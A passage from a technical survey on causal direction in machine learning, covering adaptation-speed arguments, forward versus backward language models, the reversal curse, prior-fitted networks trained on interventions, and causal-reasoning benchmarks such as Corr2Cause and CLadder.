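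The difference between the A→B and B→A models grows with the number of values each variable can take. Let A cause B, with N possible values for each. P(A) has N − 1 free parameters, because the probabilities must sum to 1. P(B | A) has one distribution over B for each value of A, so it has N(N − 1) free parameters. If only P(A) changes, the A→B model has to relearn N − 1 parameters. The B→A model generally has to relearn both P(B) and P(A | B), which have (N − 1) + N(N − 1) = N² − 1 parameters in total. With N = 10, that is 9 parameters for the A→B model and 99 for the B→A model.

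Bengio and colleagues also prove that if a model has correctly learned a conditional distribution with the right causes as inputs, and the intervention does not change that distribution, the expected gradient on the parameters of that distribution is zero. Training on the new data therefore leaves P(B | A) unchanged, apart from noise. They then argue that the number of examples a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters it has to relearn.

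Their first experiment used N = 10. They generated 100 original distributions and 100 changes to P(A) for each, for a total of 10,000 runs. In every run, both models started with a good fit to the original distribution, then updated on new examples one at a time. The A→B model adapted faster, and the gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples. Both models reached the same fit with enough new data, so causal direction is easier to infer from many short episodes after different interventions than from one long episode.

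### Turning speed into a score

To test direction this way, the learner needs a score that is higher for models that adapt faster. Bengio and colleagues use the product, over an episode, of the probabilities that a model assigns to each new example just before updating on it. The products for the two models are written L(A→B) and L(B→A). A model that adapts quickly assigns higher probabilities early on, so its product is larger.

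The learner's belief that A causes B is σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), where γ is a single adjustable number. The objective is to minimize the regret

R = −log[ σ(γ) · L(A→B) + (1 − σ(γ)) · L(B→A) ].

The gradient of the loss with respect to γ is σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ = log L(A→B) − log L(B→A). Suppose γ starts at 0, so the belief in A→B, σ(γ), is 0.5. If Δ is 2 in the first episode, the gradient is 0.5 − 0.88 = −0.38, and a gradient step with learning rate 1 raises γ to 0.38 and the belief to 0.59. Over many episodes, the belief converges to whichever direction has the higher average log-likelihood. In experiments with N = 10 and N = 100, the belief in the correct direction rose from 0.5 to nearly 1 within 500 episodes.

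### Distance, and why the wrong direction can win

The parameter count doesn't fully explain the speed. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that the standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent typically don't depend on how many parameters must change. They depend on how far the parameters have to move. For the averaged version of the algorithm, the expected error left after T steps is at most

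(δ/c + cB²) / (2√T),

where δ is the squared distance between the starting parameters and the best ones, c sets the step size and B is a bound on the gradients. B is the same for both causal directions, so the bounds differ mainly through δ. An upper bound doesn't prove that one model is actually faster, but in their simulations δ correlated well with the error left after 100 steps.

When the intervention changes the cause, Le Priol and colleagues prove that δ is at least N times larger for the wrong direction. The reason is visible in Bayes' rule:

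log P(A | B) = log P(A) + log P(B | A) − log P(B).

The models store probabilities as logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant. If P(A) changes and P(B | A) doesn't, the logits of P(A | B) shift by the same amount as those of P(A). The B→A model has a separate set of these logits for each of the N values of B, so it has to make the A→B model's entire adjustment N times and also adjust P(B).

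The result is different when the intervention sets the effect. Suppose that in the original town, someone draws lots each morning so that the person wears shorts on 80% of days whatever the weather. Here is how far each model has to move, measured as the sum of squared changes in log-odds:

| Intervention | Sun → shorts (right) | Shorts → sun (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Sun on 90% of days | 4.8 | 12.0 |
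| Shorts on 80% of days, by lot | 13.5 | 11.6 |

In the second row, the wrong model is closer to its target, even though three of its numbers have to change and only two of the right model's do. In the right model, the chance of shorts has to change to 0.8 from both 0.9 and 0.1, and the change from 0.1 is very large. In the wrong model, only P(shorts) has to change to 0.8, and both conditional probabilities change to 0.5.

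Le Priol and colleagues show in general that after an intervention on the effect, the right direction has the advantage only if the effect's new distribution lies within a certain distance of a central point. Both the distance and the point depend on the original distribution. If A and B were originally independent, the distance is zero. The B→A model then only has to relearn P(B), while the A→B model has to relearn every row of P(B | A), so the B→A model is never at a disadvantage.

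This is a serious problem for the method, because a learner that doesn't know the causal direction can't tell whether an intervention changed the cause or the effect. A mixture of interventions may still favor the right direction on average. Le Priol and colleagues tested this with variables that take 20 values, and the result depended on how they generated the original distributions. When they drew P(A) and each row of P(B | A) uniformly at random, as Bengio and colleagues had done, the right direction adapted faster after interventions on the cause, and the wrong direction adapted faster after interventions on the effect. The difference was larger for interventions on the cause, so the right direction was faster in an equal mix.

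But that way of generating distributions also makes an intervention unnecessary. P(B) is an average of many random rows, so it tends to be flatter than P(A). A learner that guesses that the variable with the flatter distribution is the effect is wrong only about 0.1% of the time when N = 10. Le Priol and colleagues therefore also generated distributions with a method that treats the two variables symmetrically. The right direction then had only a slight advantage after interventions on the cause, and neither direction had an advantage after interventions on the effect. An equal mix of the two kinds of intervention gave no usable signal, because errors after interventions on the effect were about ten times larger and hid the slight advantage. For ten-dimensional Gaussian variables, the right direction again had a slight advantage after changes to the cause and none after changes to the effect.

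Later work has mostly kept the idea of localized change and relied less on speed. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) skips the adaptation and directly measures how much P(B | A) and P(A | B) change after an intervention. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) extends the distance analysis to models with three variables and again finds that the wrong direction converges faster if the change goes beyond a certain range. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) compares monolithic models with models that have a separate module for each variable. The modular models adapted considerably faster, but those with the correct causal graph were only slightly faster than other modular ones. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from modularity itself.

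### What a sequence model's order represents

That last finding suggests the idea may not work for language models. The proofs about adaptation speed assume that each conditional distribution has its own parameters, so that one can change while the others stay fixed. A transformer language model computes every next-token distribution with the same weights, so the proofs don't establish which direction it would adapt to faster.

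The method also assumes that the learner observes the causal variables directly. Tokens are not causal variables, except in artificial languages. Bengio and colleagues recovered two causal variables from mixtures of them, but their learner only had to find a single rotation angle.

A language model factors the probability of a text from the first token to the last, but by the chain rule any other order would be equally valid. Word order also need not match causal order. *C²DLM* (2025) gives the example "Lung cancer is caused by smoking", in which the effect comes first. A left-to-right model predicts the cause from the effect in this sentence, but would predict the effect from the cause if the sentence began with smoking. The writer may have learned the fact in either order.

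A study of "direction" in text may be about the order of the tokens, which of two texts someone wrote in response to the other, or causes in the world that the text describes. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others.

### Which text came first

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) studies pairs of texts or labels in which a person produced one in response to the other. If a translator turns an English sentence into Spanish, the English sentence is the cause and the Spanish one the effect. This is causation in the interventional sense, because changing the English sentence would change the translation, but editing the translation would not change the original. Predicting the effect from the cause, such as a summary from an article, is called causal learning, while predicting the cause from the effect, such as a reviewer's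 opinion from the review, is called anticausal learning.

Their predictions come from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which states that the distribution of the cause contains no information about how the cause produces the effect. If so, extra unlabelled inputs shouldn't help in causal learning, because they only provide information about the distribution of the cause. They can help in anticausal learning. For example, unlabelled reviews may fall into two clusters, which may correspond to happy and unhappy customers. But adapting a model to a new domain should work better in causal learning, because the mechanism from input to output should stay the same when the inputs change.

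Jin and colleagues checked both predictions against published results:

| Technique | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding unlabelled inputs | +0.04 points (55 results) | +1.70 points (50 results) |
| Adapting to a new domain | +5.18 points (22 results) | +1.26 points (11 results) |

Both differences are statistically significant and have the predicted sign. But the two kinds of task differ in more than causal direction. The causal group includes parsing, tagging and summarization, while typical anticausal tasks classify a review's sentiment or attributes of its author. Jin and colleagues also warn that research effort and selective publication may have exaggerated the differences.

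Translation allows a fairer comparison because the same two languages can appear in either role. The principle implies that describing the original first, and then the translation given the original, should take fewer bits in total than the reverse. This was true in five of six datasets. For Spanish translations of English originals, the total was 2,080 kilobits with the original first and 2,427 with the translation first. The exception was English translations of French originals, where the total was 759 kilobits with the original first and 703 with the translation first.

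In both English–French datasets, starting with English gave the shorter description, whichever language was the original. This looks more like an effect of the language than of causal direction. In the other two language pairs, the shorter order switched when the original language did. The experiment therefore gives some support for the idea that causal direction leaves a trace in text, but only from two of three pairs, and Jin and colleagues had no established way to test the result's significance. It also concerns only which text came first. A model could distinguish originals from translations perfectly without having learned anything about the causal relations that texts describe, such as what causes cancer.

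### Predicting text backward

Token order is much easier to study, since researchers can reverse it and retrain. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained pairs of models that were identical except that one predicted the next token and the other predicted the previous one. The chain rule gives a text the same total probability in either direction, so if both models learned the true distribution, their average losses would be equal.

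In practice the forward models did slightly better. At 405 million parameters and a context of 256 tokens, the backward model's loss was 0.76% higher in English (2.902 against 2.880) and 2.65% higher in French. The forward model also had lower loss in the other languages tested. The gap grew with the length of the context and usually with the size of the model. In the smallest English pair, with 4.9 million parameters each, the backward model's loss was 0.33% lower.

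Papadopoulos and colleagues explain the gap by how hard each direction is to compute. They built a dataset of strings containing two prime numbers followed by their product. Factoring is much harder than multiplying, though the primes and the product determine each other. No model can get below an average loss of about 17.6 nats per string (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The forward model reached about 22 and the backward model about 30. The backward model could extract less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product alone.

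The forward model won on this dataset because the order of the tokens matched the easier computation, not because it followed the causal direction from primes to product. If the same strings were written with the product first, the primes would still determine the product, but the forward model would be at a disadvantage. Causes often come first and are often the easier starting point, which may partly explain the gap in real text, but the experiment doesn't isolate this.

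Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the adaptation-speed hypothesis. They trained forward and backward models on an artificial language in which a simple rule turns one string of 20 bits into another, then changed a few entries of the rule. A small change to a rule usually makes a larger change to its inverse, so the backward model had more to relearn. After 400 training steps with six entries changed, the loss was 0.367 forward and 0.387 backward. With two entries changed, the losses were 0.347 and 0.353, a difference within the margin of error. This is evidence that transformers can adapt faster in the direction where a change is sparse. But the researchers chose the forward direction to be the sparse one. With real text, nobody knows in advance which direction is sparse, or whether it matches the causal direction.

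Two follow-ups from 2025 also suggest that the forward advantage isn't a general rule about causes. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that the training objective doesn't depend on the direction of the text, even though the statistics of human language change when the text runs backward. In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) find that models trained from right to left can beat left-to-right ones on some multiple-choice questions. They attribute the differences to factors such as calibration, how easy each direction is to compute and how much uncertainty remains in it.

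Reversing the order of a text's sentences, but not the words within them, might come closer to reversing the order of events. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) measures how much less probable a text becomes under GPT-2 when its sentences or its tokens are reversed. Five language models generated the texts, some of which described causal sequences. Reversing the sentences had a significantly larger effect on the causal texts for three generators, and there was no significant difference for the other two. Reversing the tokens had a smaller effect on the causal texts for three generators.

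*Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (November 2026), a reply, explains that reversing the tokens destroys the grammar, so the measure mostly reflects how ungrammatical the reversed text is. It also notes that "causal" here only means that a language model was asked for a causal sequence of sentences. Nobody checked the texts against an intervention or a known causal structure, so the sentence-level result is about the order in which stories usually present events.

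### The reversal curse

The best-known result about direction in language models is the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the name and description in the same order. When prompted with a description, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time for facts it had seen with the description first. For facts it had seen only with the name first, it was right 0.0% of the time, and its probability for the correct name was no higher than for a random one.

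The same pattern appeared in a weaker form with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given a parent it had named correctly, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models have this problem with facts they learned in training, but they can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt.

The reversal curse shows that learning P(B | A) doesn't automatically give a language model P(A | B), though Bayes' rule connects them. It is not a failure to identify causes, because being the composer of a piece is an identity with no causal direction, and the failure occurred whether the training sentences started with the name or the description. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested reversal with training methods that hide parts of a sentence and have the model fill them in. These methods reached up to 100%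 accuracy on reversed facts, but accuracy fell to 0% if the first entity in the sentence was never hidden. Even when reversal worked, the models' internal representations looked like two separate entries, one for each direction.

Other studies also attribute the failures to prediction order. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separates word order from meaning in a controlled setting and finds that models do learn inverse relations. Training on both orders largely removed the failures. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) produces the second order automatically by reversing the training text while keeping names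 and other chosen phrases intact.

In larger models, the failure comes partly from trouble recalling stored facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95–98% of the facts in their original context. The models did worse on questions that reversed the order in the source, but not when they could choose the answer from several options. When allowed to reason before answering, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Reasoning helped most with rare facts and reversed questions.

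For causal statements, a remedy for the reversal curse also has to reverse the relation correctly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines success as predicting A from B under the inverse relation, and warns that swapping A and B without inverting the relation can produce a claim the original doesn't support. For example, "smoking causes cancer" implies that cancer is an effect of smoking, not that cancer causes smoking.

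### When word order changes causal conclusions

Word order can still affect what a model concludes about causes. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on statements about the timing of invented events, such as "event 1 preceded event 2". They then tested whether it would pick the true causal relation, in which the earlier event X caused the later event Y:

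| Wording in training | Correct answer worded "X causes Y" | Correct answer worded "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| X first ("X preceded Y") | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| Y first ("Y followed X") | 0% | 100% |

The two training sets contained the same information about time, but the model's answers followed the order of mention. Varying that order in as little as 10% of the data reduced this effect, but the model then mistakenly treated "X happened before Y" as evidence that X caused Y. It could use information about time and place to correctly rule out some causes, but it had trouble inferring causes from statements about what would have happened otherwise. Larger versions of Llama 2 did no better. These results do concern causation, but the model is now several generations old.

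Putting the tokens in causal order doesn't solve the problem either. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) trained transformers on sequences of variables from a known 64-node causal graph. Each variable's causes determine its clean value, and the sign of that value then flips with some probability (25% in the experiments). The test was to predict the clean value of one variable whose direct causes had all appeared earlier in the sequence.

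When the variables were in random order, some of the predicted variable's effects also came before it. These effects depend on the value after the flip, so they help predict whether a flip occurred. Arpit proves that the best predictor of the training data uses them, and that this makes its predictions of the clean value worse. When the training data is in causal order, effects never come before their causes, so a model doesn't learn to ignore them. Its errors rose sharply when many effects came first at test time.

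Arpit's remedy shows the model each sequence twice, once in causal order and once with the effects moved ahead of the variable. It trains the model to make the same prediction in the second case as in the first. This gave the lowest errors of the methods compared, regardless of how many effects came first. But the models had at most 85 million parameters, and the training procedure requires knowing which variables are effects.

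A variable's effects are good evidence of the value it actually took, unless someone set those effects from outside, in which case they give no information about it. They are misleading if the question is what the variable's causes would produce in a fresh run.

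## Transformers trained on records of interventions

Ordinary text rarely pairs a set of observations with the result of an intervention on the same system. Researchers can simulate such pairs and train a transformer to predict the intervention's result from the observations. Because they know every causal effect in the simulation, they can measure directly whether interventional training data help.

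### How a prior-fitted network learns about interventions

A prior-fitted network is a transformer that takes a whole dataset as input and answers a question about it without any further training. It learns to do this from synthetic datasets, which come from a distribution that its designers choose, called the prior. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained one to predict the effects of a yes-or-no treatment. Each training step works like this:

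1. Draw a random structural causal model from the prior.
2. Run the model without intervening, to produce an observational dataset D.
3. Generate new cases from the same model. For each one, record the features x before treatment, set the treatment to a random value t, and run the model to get the outcome y.
4. Adjust the network to raise log q(y | do(t), x, D), where q is the probability it assigns to the outcome.

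After training, the network receives an observational dataset and a question about an intervention, but no results of interventions. It has 7.3 million parameters and took 48 hours to train on one graphics card.

Robertson and colleagues prove that this training minimizes the average divergence between the network's predictions and the true interventional distributions, where the average is over causal models drawn from the prior. The ideal network therefore outputs

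p(y | do(t), x, D) = ∫ p(y | do(t), x, ψ) · p(ψ | D) dψ.

Here ψ is a causal model, and p(ψ | D) is its probability given the dataset D. The network averages the predictions of every causal model that could have produced D, weighting each by this probability.

Training on records of interventions can't identify effects that the data don't determine. Suppose the record of shorts and ice cream has no weather column, and the prior contains only two kinds of world that fit it. In one, shorts cause the whole difference, so P(ice cream | do(shorts)) is 0.74. In the other, a hidden cause is responsible, and the probability is 0.5. The ideal network predicts 0.62 if the two are equally common in the prior and about 0.55 if hidden causes are four times as common, however long the record is.

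*Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir et al., 2026) shows the same behavior in a trained network. In one test, a treatment T affects Y linearly with Gaussian noise, so the causal direction cannot be identified from the data. The network predicted an equal mix of the distributions for T→Y and Y→T. When given the direction as an extra input, it predicted the correct distribution. The paper's networks can also use partial knowledge, for example that smoking causes cancer, directly or indirectly, when the other causal relations are unknown.

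Other networks of this kind build stronger assumptions into the prior. CausalPFN trains only on worlds where the recorded features account for all confounding. Ma and colleagues train a separate network for each of several causal structures. With enough data, these networks can recover the true effect if their assumptions hold, but Reuter and colleagues warn that they are unsuitable otherwise. Do-PFN and two similar networks, MACE-TNP and ACTIVA, allow any causal graph and predict a wider range of outcomes to reflect the remaining uncertainty.

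Robertson and colleagues isolated the effect of interventional training by comparing Do-PFN with Dont-PFN, a network that used the same prior but learned to predict observational outcomes. Across six causal structures, with 100 synthetic datasets for each, Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better. It also did better when a hidden confounder made the exact effect unidentifiable, and its predictions were suitably uncertain in that case. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the data can still rule out some causal models. The reliability of this inference depends on how closely real mechanisms resemble those in the prior, and most of the evidence comes from synthetic data. The tests on two real datasets also used simulated outcomes as the correct answers.

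### Simpson's paradox as a test

Simpson's paradox occurs when two variables are associated in one direction in a whole population and in the opposite direction within every subgroup. Suppose a clinic gives a drug mostly to severe cases:

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 160 of 400 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
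| All | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered less often overall, yet the drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 points in both groups. Someone who saw only the bottom row would therefore get the sign of the effect wrong. If severity is the only confounder, 65% of patients would recover if everyone took the drug, and 55% would recover if no one did.

*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) uses simulated worlds in which correlation and causal effect have opposite signs. A hidden variable Z raises X and lowers Y, while X itself raises Y. In all 50 test worlds, X and Y were negatively correlated, but raising X raised Y.

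Xun trained a transformer with 25.7 million parameters on worlds with 5 to 12 variables. Each training sample contained a few records from one world, followed by a question about the value of Y when X is set to some number. To test the network, Xun asked it for Y at five values of X between −1 and 1 and fitted a line to the answers. Xun classed the result as correct if the slope was above 0.05, flat if it was between −0.05 and 0.05, and reversed if it was below −0.05.

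The first experiment varied α, the share of training samples that came from interventions. The records in the context were always observational:

| Interventional share α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of worlds with the correct sign | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

As α increased, the typical size of the slope grew from 0.169 to 0.384, but its sign generally stayed wrong. Xun concludes that a larger interventional share doesn't improve the network's estimates of causal direction, and that it learns the size of effects from interventions but copies their direction from the records in its context.

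### Could the sweep have found an improvement?

The sweep seems to have used only ten worlds per setting, since its scores are all in tenths and Xun reports the related ablations out of ten. That is too few to rule out a substantial improvement. If results in different worlds are independent, a network with a true accuracy of 50% will score no higher than one with a true accuracy of 30% about a quarter of the time. Xun attributes the 0.5 at α = 0 to luck, and the remaining scores are consistent with a modest rise.

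Xun's estimate of measurement noise is another reason for doubt. In a simulation, a perfect reader of four experimental results per question still got the sign wrong in 2.6 of 10 worlds, because each result was a single noisy draw. Averaging over eight sets of results reduced this to 0.9 of 10. These figures are for contexts with experimental results, so they don't transfer exactly to the sweep, but the sweep's scores differ by only one to three worlds. Training with α = 1 and observational contexts also scored 0.4 in the sweep but only 7 out of 50 (0.14) in a later, larger test, though the scoring rules may have differed slightly.

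A larger sweep would still have a more basic problem. With a hidden confounder, observational records generally can't determine the sign of the effect. Here are two linear Gaussian worlds, where Z has variance 1:

| | Hidden confounder | No confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for X | 0.9Z + noise (variance 0.19) | noise (variance 1) |
| Rule for Y | 0.4X − Z + noise (variance 0.56) | −0.5X + noise (variance 0.75) |
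| Variances of X and Y | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Covariance of X and Y | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Effect on Y of raising X by 1 | +0.4 | −0.5 |

The two worlds produce identical distributions of X and Y, so no learner can distinguish them using only observations of these two variables, however it was trained. Xun's worlds include nonlinear mechanisms, which might make the confounder detectable in a large dataset, but the network received only four records at a time.

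The training data also made copying the correlation a sensible strategy. As Xun notes, most training questions were about pairs of variables without this confounding, where the correlation had the right sign. More interventional samples would confirm that pattern. To do well on the test worlds, the network would have needed to recognize a confounded pair from four records and to have learned in training that this generator always gives such pairs a positive effect. It would then be relying on a fact about the generator rather than inferring the effect from that world's data.

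So the sweep supports the narrower conclusion that interventional training doesn't let a network recover a sign that its context doesn't determine. It doesn't test whether a larger interventional share helps when the context contains enough information, because Xun didn't vary α for contexts with experimental results.

### Putting experiments in the context

Xun's main comparison kept α at 1 and changed the records in the context, in training as well as in testing. Some contexts included probes, which are records of experiments that set X and measured every other variable. The same 50 worlds gave these results:

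| Records in the context | Correct | Flat | Reversed | Average slope ÷ true slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 | −0.29 |
| Observations and probes | 18 | 13 | 19 | −0.09 |
| Probes only | 41 | 5 | 4 | +0.42 |
| Probes only, harder training worlds | 40 | 6 | 4 | +0.48 |

With only probes in the context, the network reversed the sign no more often than would be expected from measurement noise. This task is much easier, because the network can read the effect from experiments on the variable in the question. The mixed context is more informative about how the network weighs evidence. There, the network still reversed the sign in 19 worlds, even though the context included probes that showed the correct sign. Doubling the number of probes from two to four did not change the counts.

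Erasing the observations helped the network that had learned from mixed contexts, even without retraining. It got 7 of 9 worlds right, and its average slope rose from −0.09 to +0.56 of the true slope. In a larger test with four probes, it was correct in 31 of 37 worlds with one observational record, 22 with two and 17 with four. Replacing the numbers in the observational records with zeros raised the number of worlds it got right from 16 to 25 of 33. The network's output therefore depended on what the records contained, not just on their presence.

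Xun infers that the network had learned to use experimental results and that the observations suppressed this ability. But every test world had a positive effect, as did the confounded pairs in training, so a network that defaulted to "positive" would also score well once the misleading observations were gone.

A transfer test showed that the networks had such a bias. Xun converted causal models from CLadder, a 2023 generator of causal reasoning questions, into the networks' format. Of 50 worlds with a confounder, 27 had a negative effect. The probe-only network predicted a positive effect in 24 of these, and the network trained on mixed contexts in 25. When the effect was positive, both networks' predictions rose with its true size (with correlations of about 0.5), so they did respond to evidence in those worlds.

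Xun then retrained the networks on worlds where the effect was equally likely to be positive or negative. On worlds like those in training, the probe-only network's slope reached 0.74 of the true slope, which is better evidence that a transformer can learn to read causal direction from experiments. The slope of the network with mixed contexts stayed near zero. Balancing the signs in training didn't remove either network's positive bias on the CLadder worlds.

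Xun also repeated the main comparison with networks of 0.93 billion parameters. The mixed-context network reversed the sign in 14 of 44 usable worlds, against 3 of 50 for the probe-only network. The large probe-only network was correct in 14 worlds, compared with 41 for the small one, and flat in 33. It had trained for the same number of steps as the small one but with a lower learning rate, and Xun couldn't separate the effects of training budget and recipe. The gap in reversals persisted, but the comparison can't show how a well-trained large model would behave.

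### DoTime: an advantage from interventional training

In *DoTime*, Thumm, Anthony and Chen (2026) got a more favorable result with simulated time series. They trained pairs of prior-fitted networks with identical capacity, one on interventional data and the other only on observational data. Both then predicted how an intervention would change an outcome. The main score, direction accuracy, was the share of predictions with the right sign.

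They used three causal structures. In the back-door structure, the confounder is recorded, so an analyst can adjust for it as with the weather. In the front-door structure, the confounder is hidden, but the treatment acts only through a recorded intermediate variable. In the instrumental-variable structure, a recorded variable shifts the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. The table gives the interventional network's advantage in percentage points:

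| Structure | Series of 200 steps | Range over four lengths | Average of three training runs | Range with a second prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-door | 14 | 12 to 17 | 14 | 5 to 7 |
| Front-door | 8 | 7 to 8 | 4 | 3 to 9 |
| Instrumental variable | 5 | 3 to 5 | 9 | −2 to 1 |

The back-door result is the most reliable. In series of 200 steps, direction accuracy was 78% for the interventional network and 63% for its observational counterpart. The interventional network had an advantage on all three structures in every training run with the main prior. With the second prior, whose series are designed to move away from their running average, the advantage on the instrumental-variable structure disappeared.

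Thumm and colleagues also tested whether the gain came only from knowing the value of the intervention at test time. They gave that value to TabPFN and Chronos-2, two existing models without interventional training, and neither improved. This supports the view that the gain came from the training data.

The advantage is relative, though. Across the benchmark's eight causal structures, a more general interventional network scored 66%, while a baseline that repeated the outcome's pre-intervention average scored 67%. The baseline doesn't use the intervention, so a good direction score alone isn't evidence of causal inference. The comparison between twins is more useful because the networks differ only in their training data. On two sets of series with dynamics the network hadn't trained on, the advantage was −1 and +2 points, too small to matter.

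DoTime and Xun's sweep differ in whether the answer can be determined from the observations. DoTime's back-door and front-door structures make the effect identifiable, and its instrumental-variable structure does so under further assumptions, such as linearity. Each network in DoTime's main comparison also trained on only one structure, so it could learn the adjustment for that structure. Xun's network trained on many different graphs, and its test questions involved a hidden confounder that couldn't be inferred from four observational records.

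The results also depend on the choice of test cases. Xun selected only worlds where a hidden confounder gives the correlation the opposite sign to the effect. Thumm and colleagues didn't select for this, but they tested a structure with a hidden confounder and no way to identify the effect. The interventional network's advantage there was 3 points, and even the observational network got the sign right 85% of the time. Thumm and colleagues explain that a hidden confounder can distort the size of an effect without changing its sign.

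The two studies are therefore compatible. Interventional training can teach a network how to use the evidence in its context, and DoTime finds a gain of this kind. In Xun's sweep, the evidence didn't contain the required answer.

### Corr2Cause

General language models aren't trained on millions of simulated interventions in a fixed format, so researchers test them with causal questions in words. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 such questions. Each one lists the correlations and conditional independences among two to six variables and states that there are no hidden variables. The model has to decide whether a causal claim, such as "A directly causes B", follows. The claim is valid only if it holds in every graph in the Markov equivalence class.

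The task is therefore deductive, and a short program can solve it. The PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal graphs, starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the links that an independence rules out. It then orients the v-structures and works out which other directions follow.

Only about 15% of the claims in the test set are valid, so Jin and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the share of "valid" answers that are right with the share of valid claims found. Scores have risen a lot:

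| Model and method | Year | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2023 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 29.1 |
| BART MNLI, the best without fine-tuning | 2023 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 2025 | 64.6 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 2025 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 2025 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 2025 | 83.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 93.2 |

A fine-tuned model, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, had already scored 94.7 in 2023. But its score fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues paraphrased the claims and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables. This means that much of what it had learned was about the wording.

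*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports the 2025 scores, which are for models that were not fine-tuned. The prompts laid out the steps of the PC algorithm, either all at once or one stage at a time, so the scores partly measure how well a model can carry out a procedure it is given. The GLM-5.1 score is from *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026). That paper's agent method also reached 81–82 with the strongest models on an extended version with up to 24 variables.

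Models can still make mistakes when they reason at length. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) gives a five-variable example in which a model wrote 47,000 characters, wrongly ruled out one link, and so missed a common effect of two variables.

### CLadder

CLadder, which came out in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions about small causal models. The questions cover association, intervention and what would have happened otherwise, and usually include the graph and some probabilities. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions and tested models from several generations:

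| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |
| Random forest trained on surface features | 86.8% | – |

The last row is the problem because its random forest, a simple classifier, had no representation of the causal graph. It used features such as the length of the question, the presence of certain phrases and the first few probabilities.

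Many questions about average effects give P(Y = 1 | X = 0) and P(Y = 1 | X = 1) and ask whether setting X to 1 makes Y more likely. Comparing the two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer. A model that treats observing X as equivalent to setting X therefore does well on these questions, even though the benchmark should detect this error and the model would fail in every one of Xun's test worlds.

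Clarke and colleagues also removed parts of the questions. Removing the graph and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When some or all of the probabilities were removed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, although the remaining text no longer determined the answer. Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned the generator's patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. Fine-tuning four open models on 2,000 examples brought each above 80% accuracy, so the patterns are easy to learn.

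This is strong evidence that a high CLadder score doesn't establish causal reasoning, but it doesn't show that the models merely match patterns. GPT-5.5 scored 13 points higher when it reasoned before answering, which suggests that calculation plays some part. Clarke and colleagues also point to CounterBench, a similar benchmark on which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance with reasoning (50.3% and 52.1%). But GPT-3.5 scored 48.6%, and if several generations of models all perform near chance, the questions or the required one-word answers may be part of the reason.

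In newer tests, models analyze data. In one ranking from *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, GPT-6 came first with a pass rate of 96.1% and GPT-5.5 came eleventh with 81.0%. In another, GPT-6 came fourth with 90.4% and GPT-5.5 again came eleventh, with 69.0%.

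## How a policy's own actions change the data it meets

A policy's actions help determine what it sees next, whereas a model's answer to a question about a causal graph has no effect on the next question. Behavior cloning doesn't account for this, because it trains the policy on situations that resulted from the expert's actions, even though the policy will face situations that result from its own actions when it is used.

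### How one error leads to others

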